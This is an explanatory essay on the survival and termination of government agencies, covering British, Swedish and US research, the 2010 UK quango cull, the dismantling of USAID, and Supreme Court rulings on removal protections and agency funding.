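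Executive agencies that depended less on annual appropriations were safer, although James and colleagues describe the protection as partial. The public companies in Greasley and Hanretty's data faced a very high risk of termination in their first few years, even though they were funded mostly by fees and other outside revenue. Many were in transition to private ownership. The company that succeeded the Eastern Electricity Board, for example, was sold after one year.

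The two British studies can both be right about turnover. A change of minister within one party barely moves a government's position on a left-right scale, so Greasley and Hanretty's model would not detect ministers closing bodies their predecessors created. The bodies in their study are also harder to close just to make an impression, because many exist to reassure someone outside government who would object, whereas the executive agencies in the other study sit inside the minister's own department. Both studies conclude that politics affects survival even where which party founded a body does not predict it. Greasley and Hanretty attribute the effect to the governing party's general attitude to the size of the state, while the other study attributes it to ministers' careers.

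Media attention may also affect agency survival in more than one way. Bertelli and Sinclair (2015), in *Mass Administration Reorganization, Media Attention and the Paradox of Information*, argue that an agency's prominence with partisan audiences directly affects the decision to terminate it, while a high media profile in general can disrupt the normal monitoring of agencies and make decisions harder to interpret. They studied a mass reorganisation, in which ministers judge many agencies at once.

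### The cull of 2010

Britain began a very large reorganisation of that kind in 2010. A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May, after thirteen years of Labour government, and in October it published plans for 901 public bodies. The press called it a "bonfire of the quangos", using the informal British word for arm's-length bodies. To survive, a body had to perform a precise technical function, make impartial decisions about the distribution of taxpayers' money, or establish facts transparently and free of political interference.

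These tests resemble the reasons for independence that Greasley and Hanretty identify, and a government that applied the tests faithfully would have kept most expert bodies. But according to O'Leary, the Commons committee on public administration concluded that departments had applied them inconsistently and in some cases perhaps not at all. Many bodies told the committee that they had taken no part in the review or had not known about it, so they had little chance to defend themselves.

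The government proposed substantial change for 481 of the 901 bodies. It planned for 192 to stop being public bodies, 118 to merge into 57, and 171 to stay but be reformed. Most of the merging bodies, 101 of the 118, were local committees that advise on appointing magistrates, which would be reduced to 48. The other 17 would become nine.

Many of the bodies had a basis in statute, so ministers asked Parliament for a single Act that would let them carry out the whole programme, rather than repealing each statute separately. The bill was delayed and amended, but it became law in 2011. By January 2012, 56 of the 192 bodies had closed. The government had also decided to abolish 35 probation trusts that it had first planned to keep, as part of a wider reform of probation. It was creating new bodies too, including the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces official economic forecasts.

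The savings were a weaker part of the case. Francis Maude, the minister in charge of the programme, later told a House of Commons committee that the main motive had been accountability, with saving money secondary. In 2012 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, put the cost of the changes at more than £830 million, twice the original estimate. The programme was expected to save a net £2.6 billion over four years, but two of the 351 proposals accounted for a third of that. Of the bodies marked for abolition, 65% had no separate budget to cut.

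O'Leary tested whether age, type and founding party predicted which bodies the government decided to keep. He counted most mergers as survivals. Bodies founded under Labour had 19% higher odds of not being kept than those founded under the Conservatives, but the 95% interval runs from 27% lower to almost twice as high, so the data are consistent with anything from no hostility towards Labour's bodies to considerable hostility. Founding party was also hard to record. The Child Maintenance and Enforcement Commission counts as a Labour creation because it dates from 2008, though it inherited much of its work and staff from an agency that the Conservatives had set up.

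O'Leary's result for age is unclear. He reports that older bodies were more likely to survive, but the published coefficient for age has the same sign as the one for advisory bodies, which were more likely to end. Unless he entered the year each body was founded instead of its age, older bodies were at slightly greater risk.

A body's type made the largest difference to whether it survived. The odds of not surviving were 4.8 times as high for advisory bodies as for other bodies. O'Leary describes this as being nearly five times less likely to survive, but odds exaggerate differences in probability. If a fifth of the other bodies did not survive, the same would be true of a little over half of the advisory bodies. That gap is still large, and it is awkward given the review's promise to spare technical expertise.

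O'Leary argues that advisory committees were easy to abolish because they mostly had no staff or offices of their own, and few people outside government depended on them. Closing the Government Hospitality Committee on the Purchase of Wines, for example, was unlikely to provoke public protest. Ministers could also close a committee without losing its advice, and many of the abolished bodies continued as expert panels within departments. The experts still gave advice, but they lost the formal distance from ministers that had made it independent.

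The Food Standards Agency had a stronger defence against abolition. Labour founded it in 2000, after a decade of food scares, because the agriculture ministry had been responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new government might abolish it. The agency stayed outside the main review and kept food safety, but lost responsibility for food labelling, where it had opposed the retailers, and for checking that food is correctly described. When horse meat turned up in beef products a few years later, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes. The need for credibility, which Greasley and Hanretty conclude had saved the agency from abolition, did not protect the part of its work that had powerful opponents.

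Dommett and Skelcher, who studied British agencies' responses to threats of termination in 2014, found that the agencies' own defence strategies affected the outcome. Being a regulator did not guarantee survival, as the government scrapped the Audit Commission, which oversaw public sector organisations. The Institute for Government, a think tank, later named the commission among the bodies that ministers had closed without properly understanding their work, according to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*. The institute counted 500 advisory bodies in 2010 and just over 100 about twelve years later.

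Labour has since taken up the same cause, and by April 2025 its government had announced its own review of public bodies. A Conservative MP supported the review in the Commons but complained that ministers were creating dozens of new quangos at the same time (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2025). When both parties promise to cut the number of agencies but keep founding new ones, knowing which party founded an agency may be of little help in predicting whether it will close.

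### Evidence from Sweden

Swedish data do show an effect of party hostility when researchers look at who runs an agency instead of who founded it. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every agency in the Swedish executive administration between 1960 and 2014. Agencies were considerably more likely to be terminated when an ideological opponent of the current government had appointed their head.

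Swedish agency heads serve fixed terms, so when a different party takes power, it inherits some heads appointed by its rivals. Reorganising an agency is one way to remove them. A rule meant to protect agency heads from politicians can therefore give politicians a reason to reorganise the agency. The British studies did not measure who had appointed each agency's leaders, so the same mechanism could have operated there undetected.

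## Creation by statute or by executive action

American presidents cannot change the law as easily as British governments can, so it matters more in the United States whether an agency was created by an Act of Congress or by the executive branch. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) uses a slightly revised version of Lewis's earlier data, covering 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Congress established 42% of them by statute. Presidents and department heads created the rest through executive orders, departmental orders and reorganisation plans.

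### What a statute adds

A statute stays in force until another law repeals it, so an agency's defenders can use the veto points in Congress, including the committees that authorise and fund it. Ronald Reagan sent Congress a bill to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, but Congress did not pass it, and the commission lasted until 1995. Lewis points out that an agency created by order has no authorising committee with a natural interest in defending it.

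A statute can also create duties that people outside government can enforce. If an Act requires an agency to decide an application by a certain date, an applicant harmed by the delay can ask a federal court to order a decision. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires, not a general improvement in how an agency does its job. A statute that merely establishes an agency, or permits it to do something, therefore gives outsiders little to enforce. Executive orders usually give them nothing to enforce, because most include a standard clause stating that the order creates no right enforceable in court.

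When a president revokes the order behind an agency, or a secretary closes a bureau set up by departmental order, a statute may still authorise the work. Congress often gives a power to the president or a secretary, who delegates it to a bureau. Closing the bureau returns the power to that official, who must still carry out whatever the law requires but can assign the work to another organisation.

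Reorganisation plans fell between executive orders and statutes. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a progressive legal group, describes their history in a court brief arguing that presidents cannot restructure the government without permission from Congress. Congress first gave that permission in 1932, at Herbert Hoover's request, but only for transferring and consolidating functions. In 1933 it let the president abolish agencies too, though not whole departments, and Franklin Roosevelt used this power to abolish the US Shipping Board and the Board of Indian Commissioners. Under the 1939 Act, the president submitted a plan that took effect unless Congress rejected it.

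This meant that an agency's defenders could no longer save it by doing nothing. They had to organise a vote within a short period, on a plan they could not amend. In response, Congress at various times exempted cabinet departments and independent regulators, and it gave every reorganisation law an end date.

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not block executive action by a vote that never went to the president for signature. A 1984 Act therefore required Congress to approve each reorganization plan by joint resolution, which made a plan almost as hard to adopt as an ordinary law. The president's authority to propose plans expired at the end of that year. George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, in his first term, all asked for it back, but Congress did not renew it. Congress had also ratified the earlier plans in 1984, so the Environmental Protection Agency, which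 Richard Nixon created by plan in 1970, now has firmer legal protection than its origin suggests. Lewis still counts such agencies as products of executive action.

### Why founders insulate agencies

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that a group in power does not own the agencies it creates, so whoever governs next can redirect or wreck them. Interest groups know this, and they value a policy less if they expect it to be short-lived. An agency's founders therefore write a detailed mandate, fix the agency's procedures, limit political oversight and hire professionals who will defend their own autonomy. They put these protections in a statute because the many veto points in American lawmaking make a statute hard to undo.

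Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast offered a different explanation in the same year. In their account, the House, the Senate and the president could all gain from a new policy, but each fears that the others will change it later. The president is the greatest worry because he can change how an agency behaves without new legislation. A precise law with strict procedures prevents this, so the three can agree to the policy. The politicians who write such a law are protecting their deal from one another as well as from their successors.

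Lewis sees a weakness in both theories. Founders insulate an agency because an election may bring their opponents to power, but the same election may give those opponents the votes to repeal the protection. So the difficulty of passing laws cannot fully explain why insulated agencies last. He argues that Congress is also less inclined to end them. An agency that the president cannot easily steer should stay closer to the wishes of the median member of Congress, which change more slowly than the occupant of the White House.

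Insulation has drawbacks, so founders have to decide whether it is worthwhile. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) models this choice as a repeated contest between two groups, with chance determining which one holds power each time.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a policy is worth 100 units a term to its creators, and that rigid rules to insulate it from opponents reduce that to 80. Without the rules, opponents end the policy whenever they govern, and the creators restore it when they return. If the creators expect to govern in a share *p* of future terms, the uninsulated policy is worth an average of 100*p* units a term to them. Insulation therefore benefits them if they expect to govern in fewer than 80% of future terms. A party that expects to win six terms in ten gains 20 units a term from insulation, and one that expects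 to win nine in ten loses 10.

The 80% figure depends on two simplifications. The creators value future terms as much as the present one, and they lose nothing when their opponents' programme runs beside their own. The general condition for insulation, when the rival leaves its own programme unprotected, is

α > (1 − δ + δγ) / (1 − δ + δγ + δβ(1 − γ)).

Here α is the share of the policy's value that remains after insulation (0.8 in the example), β is the share of a programme's value that remains when both sides' programmes run together, γ is the creators' chance of governing in any term, and δ is the weight they give to each term relative to the one before. As δ and β approach 1, the right-hand side approaches γ, which gives the 80% rule. If each programme loses a quarter of its value when both run, the protected policy is worth 60 units when opponents govern, and the cut-off falls to 75%.

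The model assumes that insulation is permanent, which overstates how well it lasts. If protection failed in a quarter of the terms when opponents governed, the cut-off in the simple example would also be 75%. Founders have less reason to seek a statute if they doubt it will last.

De Figueiredo disagrees with Moe mainly about who will insulate. In de Figueiredo's model, the group that seldom wins is the most likely to do so, whereas Moe expected uncertain elections to make founders protective in general. A group that usually governs has less need to insulate because it can repair any damage when it returns to power. De Figueiredo illustrates the model with American tariffs. Between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen of thirty Congresses and Democrats in five. Republicans raised tariffs when they held power and did little to lock the increases in. In 1934, Democrats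 moved authority over tariff cuts from Congress to the president, expecting presidents of either party to favour freer trade than Congress did.

The example supports the general idea but not the usual American method of insulation, because the Democrats protected their policy by giving the president more control. It was also chosen to fit the theory, so it is an illustration rather than a test.

Where a new majority can easily repeal a law, parties can hardly insulate their agencies by statute, so the agencies' survival depends on each side's restraint. De Figueiredo concludes in the published version of the article (2002) that, in systems with few veto points, groups cooperate most readily when elections are least predictable. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and equal chances of winning, the two sides can sustain restraint if each keeps more than 55 of its 100 units when both programmes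 run. A side that expects to win 80% of the time needs to keep more than 82. This gives a formal basis to Greasley and Hanretty's suggestion that British parties may spare each other's agencies for fear of retaliation.

Moe was especially concerned that protecting an agency can make it less effective. He warned that politics leads founders to choose structures they would reject on technical grounds, with too many rules and too little discretion, so an agency may work badly by design. Opponents can weaken it further because founders need some of their votes. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, labour groups had to accept concessions to business, including a separate research institute, that Moe thought had crippled the agency.

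De Figueiredo replies that founders will not insulate an agency when the drawbacks are too great. But founders can misjudge those drawbacks. Protective rules that cause visible failures may shorten an agency's life through the process that Carpenter and Lewis describe, in which bad news accumulates until politicians act.

### The effect of a statute on survival

In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and David Lewis studied 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Those created by executive action were much less insulated from presidential control than those Congress created. Presidents also created more agencies on their own when Congress found it harder to legislate. Agencies created by order therefore tend to differ from statutory ones in several ways, so a simple comparison of their lifespans would mix the effects of the statute with those of the other differences.

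Lewis tried to separate these effects two years later. He modeled how long agencies last and, separately, their yearly risk of ending. The second model also accounted for turnover, war and unemployment. The table converts his coefficients, and each row compares agencies that are otherwise alike on the measures in his models.

| Feature | Expected lifetime, compared with agencies without it | Change in hazard rate |
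|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 times | −46% |
| Ever exempt from reorganisation plans | 11.6 times | −90% |
| Bypasses normal White House budget review | 4.1 times | −70% |
| Fixed terms for appointees | 1.5 times | −37% |
| Required balance of parties among appointees | 3.2 times | −54% |
| Headed by a board or commission | 0.5 times | +99% |
| Regulatory function | 2.6 times | −55% |

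The estimated effect of creation by statute is solid but imprecise, with a 95% interval running from a lifetime about 15% longer to one more than twice as long. Lewis reports that a statutory agency is 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years and 20 to 30 points more likely to last fifty. The fifty-year figure does not follow from his main published model, in which a statute adds at most 14 points to the chance of survival at any age. One of his alternative models allows a gap of about 20 points, which may be the source. In the main model, an agency with a 25% chance of lasting fifty years would have about a 37% chance if Congress had created it by statute, so most such agencies would still end within fifty years.

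The very large figure for exemption from reorganisation plans deserves little weight because only one exempt agency in the data ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Even that was partly a change of name, since Congress moved its education work to a new department and renamed the rest Health and Human Services. The budget-review group is also small, with 39 agencies, and mixes government corporations with offices of Congress and the courts.

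Lewis's explanation for the results, that insulated agencies please Congress, is harder to verify. He had no measure of each agency's policies, so he assumed that insulated agencies stayed closer to the median member's views. His indirect evidence is that agencies with fixed terms or party balance requirements tend to last longer, although neither feature makes an agency much harder to abolish. This suggests that survival depends on more than the difficulty of passing a law. However, the evidence for fixed terms is weak and passes only his looser significance test.

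The support that wins an agency a statute may itself keep the agency alive. This is a greater difficulty, and it also affected Lewis's 2002 article. He controlled for the kind of work an agency did, its size, and whether the government was divided when the agency began. The protective effect of a statute remained when he also controlled for the size of the majority or the year of creation. But he acknowledges that the ideal control would be the strength of an agency's clientele, for which he had no measure. Some of the advantage in the table is probably due to the allies who helped pass the law.

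Lewis's estimates may also understate the legal effect of a statute, because they combine two periods in which statutes gave different protection. For much of the time he studied, presidents could end many statutory agencies by reorganisation plan, so the agencies' statutes protected them less than similar laws have since 1984. Comparing the periods before and after that change would help separate the effect of the law from the effect of political support, because the legal protection changed while the agencies' original support did not.

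### USAID

The US Agency for International Development, which ran most American foreign aid, was based first on executive action and later on statute. John F. Kennedy ordered its creation in November 1961. The Foreign Assistance Act, passed two months earlier, gave the president the power to run aid programmes but did not establish the agency. For the next 37 years the agency had no statute of its own, and it survived four changes of party in the White House.

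Congress gave USAID firmer legal standing in the Foreign Affairs Reform and Restructuring Act of 1998. The Act abolished two related agencies, the US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and moved their work into the State Department. It also briefly allowed President Clinton to do the same to USAID, but he kept it. The Act recognised USAID as a distinct establishment within the executive branch, but placed its administrator under the direct authority of the secretary of state. The Act set no minimum staff or list of programmes, and did not protect the administrator from dismissal.

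Lewis notes that there were still serious efforts to eliminate the agency in 2001, and it later survived two periods in which Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Its record up to 2025 would have supported either view of statutes. It had lasted for decades without a statute, so its political support evidently mattered, but it also had not been abolished since gaining one.

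The Trump administration dismantled USAID in less than six months in 2025. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office. In early February, officials closed the agency's headquarters and began placing most of the staff on leave, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting administrator. On 10 March, Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of the agency's programmes. Later that month, the State Department told Congress that it would absorb some of the agency's functions by 1 July and end the rest. USAID stopped delivering aid on that date. Rubio later put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge of closing what remained.

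The president could not repeal the 1998 Act, so the agency still existed in law after it had stopped operating. But the Act did not stop him from removing the agency's staff, leaders and programmes, and it specified so little about them that opponents had few precise duties to enforce in court. A more detailed law would have given them more, but it would also have restricted administrations that supported the agency, as Moe warned.

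The statute did give opponents a constitutional argument. In March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, ruled that the dismantling of USAID probably violated the separation of powers, because Congress had established the agency and only Congress could abolish it. His order restored some staff access to the agency's systems but did not reverse the programme cancellations. An appeals court suspended the order ten days later. The case was against Elon Musk and his cost-cutting team, and the appeals judges doubted that Musk was legally responsible, since other officials had approved the decisions.

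Other cases failed because the plaintiffs used the wrong legal route. In February 2025 Carl Nichols, a federal judge in Washington, refused to keep blocking the removal of staff because he thought employment disputes probably belonged before specialist labour boards. He dismissed the unions' case in July. In August an appeals court ruled against aid groups that had tried to enforce Congress's spending decisions through a constitutional claim. None of these rulings established that a president may abolish a statutory agency. But no court had restored the agency by the time it stopped delivering aid, and its staff and partner organisations would be hard to reassemble even if the plaintiffs later won.

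The wider question was still before the courts in 2026. In July 2025, the Supreme Court had let the government go ahead with planning mass layoffs, without deciding whether any particular agency's plan was lawful. A year later, the Constitutional Accountability Center filed a brief in a federal appeals court on behalf of dismissed employees of the Homeland Security and Interior departments. The brief argues that mass dismissals were an attempt to reorganise the government without the authority that lapsed in 1984, and emphasises that earlier presidents had gone to Congress when they wanted to abolish agencies created by law. Lewis's estimates come from a period when presidents generally accepted that limit, so they may overstate how well a statute protects an agency from a president who does not accept it.

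## Boards, fixed terms and protection from dismissal

The 1998 Act that recognised USAID did not stop a president from replacing the agency's head. Congress tried to limit that power at dozens of other American agencies. It put several people in charge instead of one, balanced them between the parties, gave them long terms ending in different years, and let the president dismiss them only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the protection from dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That weakened the other limits too, because most of them depended on that protection.

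### How the devices were meant to work

Congress founded the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The founding law let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

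When a board has several members, one new appointee cannot reverse the agency's policy alone. The limit on how many members can come from one party leaves room for members who have a reason to object when the majority favours its own side. Staggered terms slow down changes of control. On a five-member board with seven-year terms, about three seats fall vacant in four years if nobody leaves early, so a new president might not appoint a majority until late in the presidential term. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, which supervises the American central bank, has seven members with fourteen-year terms. One seat falls vacant every two years, so a president would need two full terms to fill four of them. But these rules do not delay a president who can dismiss members at will.

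In practice, presidents could take control of the FTC much sooner. The president chooses the chair from among the commissioners, and the outgoing chair customarily resigns. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The chair, Lina Khan, left within weeks, so Trump would have a Republican majority once the Senate confirmed his nominee for her seat. In March, before that confirmation, he fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The dismissals gave him control slightly earlier, but their more lasting effect was to remove the members most likely to dissent.

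### Protecting decisions and protecting existence

Protection from dismissal makes it harder for a president to dictate an agency's decisions. But it does not stop Congress from abolishing the agency, and it can give a president a reason to want it abolished. The Second Bank of the United States, a national bank chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, of whom the president appointed only five. Andrew Jackson, who could not control it, vetoed the extension of its charter in 1832. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts concludes that the bank's independence caused its downfall. Similarly, Swedish governments reorganised agencies more often when an opponent had appointed the head.

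In Lewis's estimates, American agencies with party-balance rules lasted longer, but agencies headed by boards ended sooner. These findings, like all the survival research from before 2026, come from a period when the law protected commissioners from dismissal and presidents mostly respected that protection. In her 2025 dissent from the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Wilcox*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that no president since the 1950s, or perhaps earlier, had tried to remove a member of a classic independent agency without a legitimate reason.

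The new law could raise or lower the risk of termination. A president who can replace an agency's leaders has less need to abolish it. But Lewis thought Congress spared insulated agencies partly because presidents could not easily control them, and Congress now has less reason to spare them. Researchers will probably need years of data on closures to tell which effect is larger.

### From Myers to Slaughter

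The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint officials but, apart from impeachment, not how officials are removed. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court considered a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without seeking that consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled that presidents must be free to remove the officials who carry out the laws for them.

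Nine years later the Court allowed a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his policies, without giving any of the reasons listed in the statute. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against the president. It reasoned that the FTC did not exercise executive power, because it filled in the details of laws for Congress and judged cases much as a court would. Humphrey had died by then, and his estate was seeking his back pay. Roosevelt had succeeded in keeping him off the commission, but after the ruling, later presidents knew that such a dismissal was unlawful, and Congress created many more independent agencies.

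The Court gradually abandoned the reasoning behind this exception. In 1988 it upheld protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, but remarked that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive. In 2020 it struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but formally left the exception for multimember commissions in place.

*Slaughter* ended that exception by six votes to three. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, that other officials exercise it on the president's behalf, and that voters can hold the president responsible only if the president can dismiss those officials. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789 when it created the first departments. Roberts held that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and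 sues companies in federal court.

Little remains of *Humphrey's Executor*. Congress may still protect the members of an agency that exercises no executive power, such as one that only helps Congress with its own work. Roberts gave investigating and providing information, the subject of an earlier ruling, as an example of work that may qualify. He did not say how much more such an agency could do before the president could fire its members.

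Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution's silence leaves the matter to Congress and the president. She wrote that they had been creating commissions protected from dismissal for about 140 years, and that the Court had already upheld this same clause. Roberts objected that the dissenters did not defend the FTC as an agency without executive power, which was the basis of the 1935 decision. The dissent has the better argument about what the Court decided in 1935, but the majority better explains the Court's reasons. Whether a court should keep a settled result after rejecting its reasoning depends on the value of precedent, not on the history of the FTC.

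The ruling left the FTC and its powers intact. In earlier cases of this kind, the Court had removed the unlawful protection from dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, worried that Congress may have given these agencies such broad powers only because it believed that presidents would not control them. Congress could grant those powers by ordinary majorities, but taking them back against a president's wishes would require enough votes to override a veto.

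### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, by five votes to four, the Court let Lisa Cook remain a governor of the Federal Reserve while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had ever fired a governor. The Court held that a governor with a fixed term and protection from dismissal must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding before being dismissed. A social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet these requirements.

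The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify her removal. Trump may try again after giving her a chance to respond, but courts can review his reasons. Roberts wrote that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

The Court also held that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional, because it continues a tradition that began with the First Bank of the United States in 1791. This is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in that case, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Five justices explicitly upheld the protection, so *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s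 Executor* (2026), a law firm's summary in The National Law Review, understates the ruling when it says that the Court has not definitively resolved the constitutional question. But the justices ruled on an emergency application in which the government had not challenged the protection, so the exception may be less secure than one established after a full trial and appeal. It may also be narrow, because the Court left open whether Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers unrelated to monetary policy.

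### What still binds a president

*Slaughter* removed one device and left the others in law, but some of them now do much less.

| Device | Effect after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Invalid for the FTC and probably for other commissions with executive power; valid for the Federal Reserve |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Set an end date but do not guarantee any time in office, unless members also have valid protection from dismissal |
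| Party-balance rules | Limit new appointments but do not make a president keep opponents or fill their seats |
| Qualifications | Still limit whom a president may appoint |
| Senate confirmation | Still required for new members where the law requires it now |
| Quorum and voting rules | Still limit what a board can do with too few members or votes |

The party-balance rule depended on protection from dismissal. A president can now dismiss the commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The rule still prevents a president from appointing five members of one party, but a commission with only two members, both from the same party, complies with it. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether party-balance rules are constitutional. Taft accepted in *Myers* that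 Congress may set reasonable qualifications for an office, but a court could decide that party membership is not a reasonable qualification.

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a board can act. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, has five seats and needs three members to decide cases, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2010. Two seats were already empty when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, so her removal left the board unable to decide cases. After similar dismissals at the FTC, the two remaining commissioners, both from the president's party, could keep working because the agency's rules base the quorum on the number of members in office, not the number of seats.

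Quorum rules give the Senate some influence over a president who wants a board to act, because it can refuse to confirm the members the board needs, but they offer no protection against a president who wants the board to stop working. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that a board could not act without a member of the minority party. The rule would have to set a fixed number of votes, such as four on a five-seat board, because a president could meet a requirement based on a share of the sitting members by dismissing the minority. Both quorum and supermajority rules could also slow an agency or prevent it from acting at all.

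The ruling covers only FTC commissioners, but Sotomayor's dissent lists other agencies whose protections are now in doubt, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board. A case about the safety board could test what is left of *Humphrey's Executor*, since the board investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute never protected commissioners from dismissal, so their independence rested on custom.

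The Court also left open the status of specialist judges, such as those of the Tax Court, and did not directly address officials appointed by agency heads. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". That language could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees, including civil servants whose job security comes from separate laws.

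### Whether agencies should be insulated

The Supreme Court majority defends presidential control mainly because it makes government accountable. If one person is in charge, voters know whom to blame and can vote that person out. Roberts adds that when an agency is shielded from the president, Congress gains influence over it, so the agency is still subject to politics. He quotes Kagan, who made this point as a law professor in 2001 and later dissented in *Slaughter*.

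Gorsuch also doubts that protection from dismissal ever put neutral experts in charge. Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated, and he seems to have owed his post mainly to party loyalty. This is a fair criticism of how presidents and senators choose commissioners, but a weaker argument against protecting the experts they do appoint. A president who can dismiss anyone may have even less reason to choose independent-minded people.

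The dissenters argue that some work should be kept at a distance from party politics, including nuclear energy, monetary policy and the safety of workplaces and consumer products, because decisions in these areas should depend on evidence and expertise rather than political favours. Staggered terms also preserve continuity, because some experienced members remain when the government changes. Gorsuch himself warns that, without insulation from presidential control, a company that offends the White House could now face a broadcasting investigation, a new trade rule and a financial prosecution from agencies that all answer to the same person. He would return agencies' lawmaking and judicial powers to Congress and the courts rather than restore the agencies' independence.

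The need for credible commitments is another reason to insulate agencies from politics. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1790 that a national bank needed private directors because suspicion of political manipulation would destroy confidence in it. Roberts relies on Hamilton in *Cook*, but the argument also applies outside monetary policy. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates many pipelines and power lines, has no eighteenth-century predecessor comparable to the First Bank, so its members have probably lost their protection from dismissal, even though the economic case for that protection is similar.

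## How funding arrangements affect survival

An agency with its own statute and a well-protected board still cannot work without money. Congress refused to fund the Bureau of Mines in 1995, and that autumn it closed two smaller bodies the same way, the Office of Technology Assessment and the Administrative Conference of the United States, while leaving their founding laws in force. How easily opponents can do this depends on where an agency's money comes from and how many people must agree to cut it off.

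### Who can stop the money

Most American agencies depend on annual appropriations. Without new legislation, an agency's statute stays in force but its appropriation runs out, so its supporters need the House, the Senate and the president to agree on funding every year.

Congress rarely lets an agency's funding lapse by accident. It funds agencies in a few large bills, and when the bills are late it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending. The danger is more serious when one chamber deliberately leaves an agency out, because its supporters would have to hold up money for many other agencies to save it. If Congress passes nothing, every agency in the unfinished bills is at risk. During the 43-day shutdown of 2025, the Trump administration sent layoff notices to about 4,200 employees at seven agencies, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*. A judge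 blocked the layoffs, and the government later settled with the unions and agreed to drop the policy behind them.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the money | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The House, the Senate or the president, by refusing to agree | Money stops at the end of the year |
| Multi-year appropriation | Congress and the president together, by passing a new law | Money continues until the period ends |
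| Fees | Congress and the president together; sometimes the payers, by leaving | Money usually continues |
| Transfer from another body | Congress and the president together; sometimes the official who must request it | Depends on whether the law requires a request |
| Line inside a parent's budget | Anyone who can stop the parent's money; often the parent's head alone | Depends on the parent's money and priorities |

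Multi-year funding gives an agency time, but a new majority can cancel it. Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit company that supported radio and television stations, two years ahead to keep broadcasters at a distance from politics. In June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel this money along with other spending. Congress agreed to cuts of roughly $9 billion and ended the corporation's federal funding, as the Cato Institute's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* (2026) recounts. Ordinary spending bills in practice need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, but a cancellation requested by the president needs only a simple majority, so a majority too small to pass a spending bill can still cancel money that an earlier bill provided.

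Money is harder to recover once an agency has promised it to someone. In August 2026, an appeals court upheld an order that stops the Environmental Protection Agency from cancelling $20 billion in climate grants. The Supreme Court could soon review the decision (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *Appeals court upholds injunction blocking EPA from axing $20B in climate grants*). Even if the decision stands, it protects the grant recipients but not the part of the agency that awarded the grants.

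Fees free an agency from annual funding votes only if the law lets it spend what it collects. The US Patent and Trademark Office charges for its services but needs an appropriation to use the income. Fees can also make an agency dependent on the companies it regulates. The Office of Thrift Supervision drew its income from the savings institutions it supervised, some of which could choose a different regulator. Critics accused it of using lax supervision to compete for them, and after the financial crisis Congress abolished it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. These mixed results are consistent with the British finding that executive agencies less dependent on appropriations were only partly safer.

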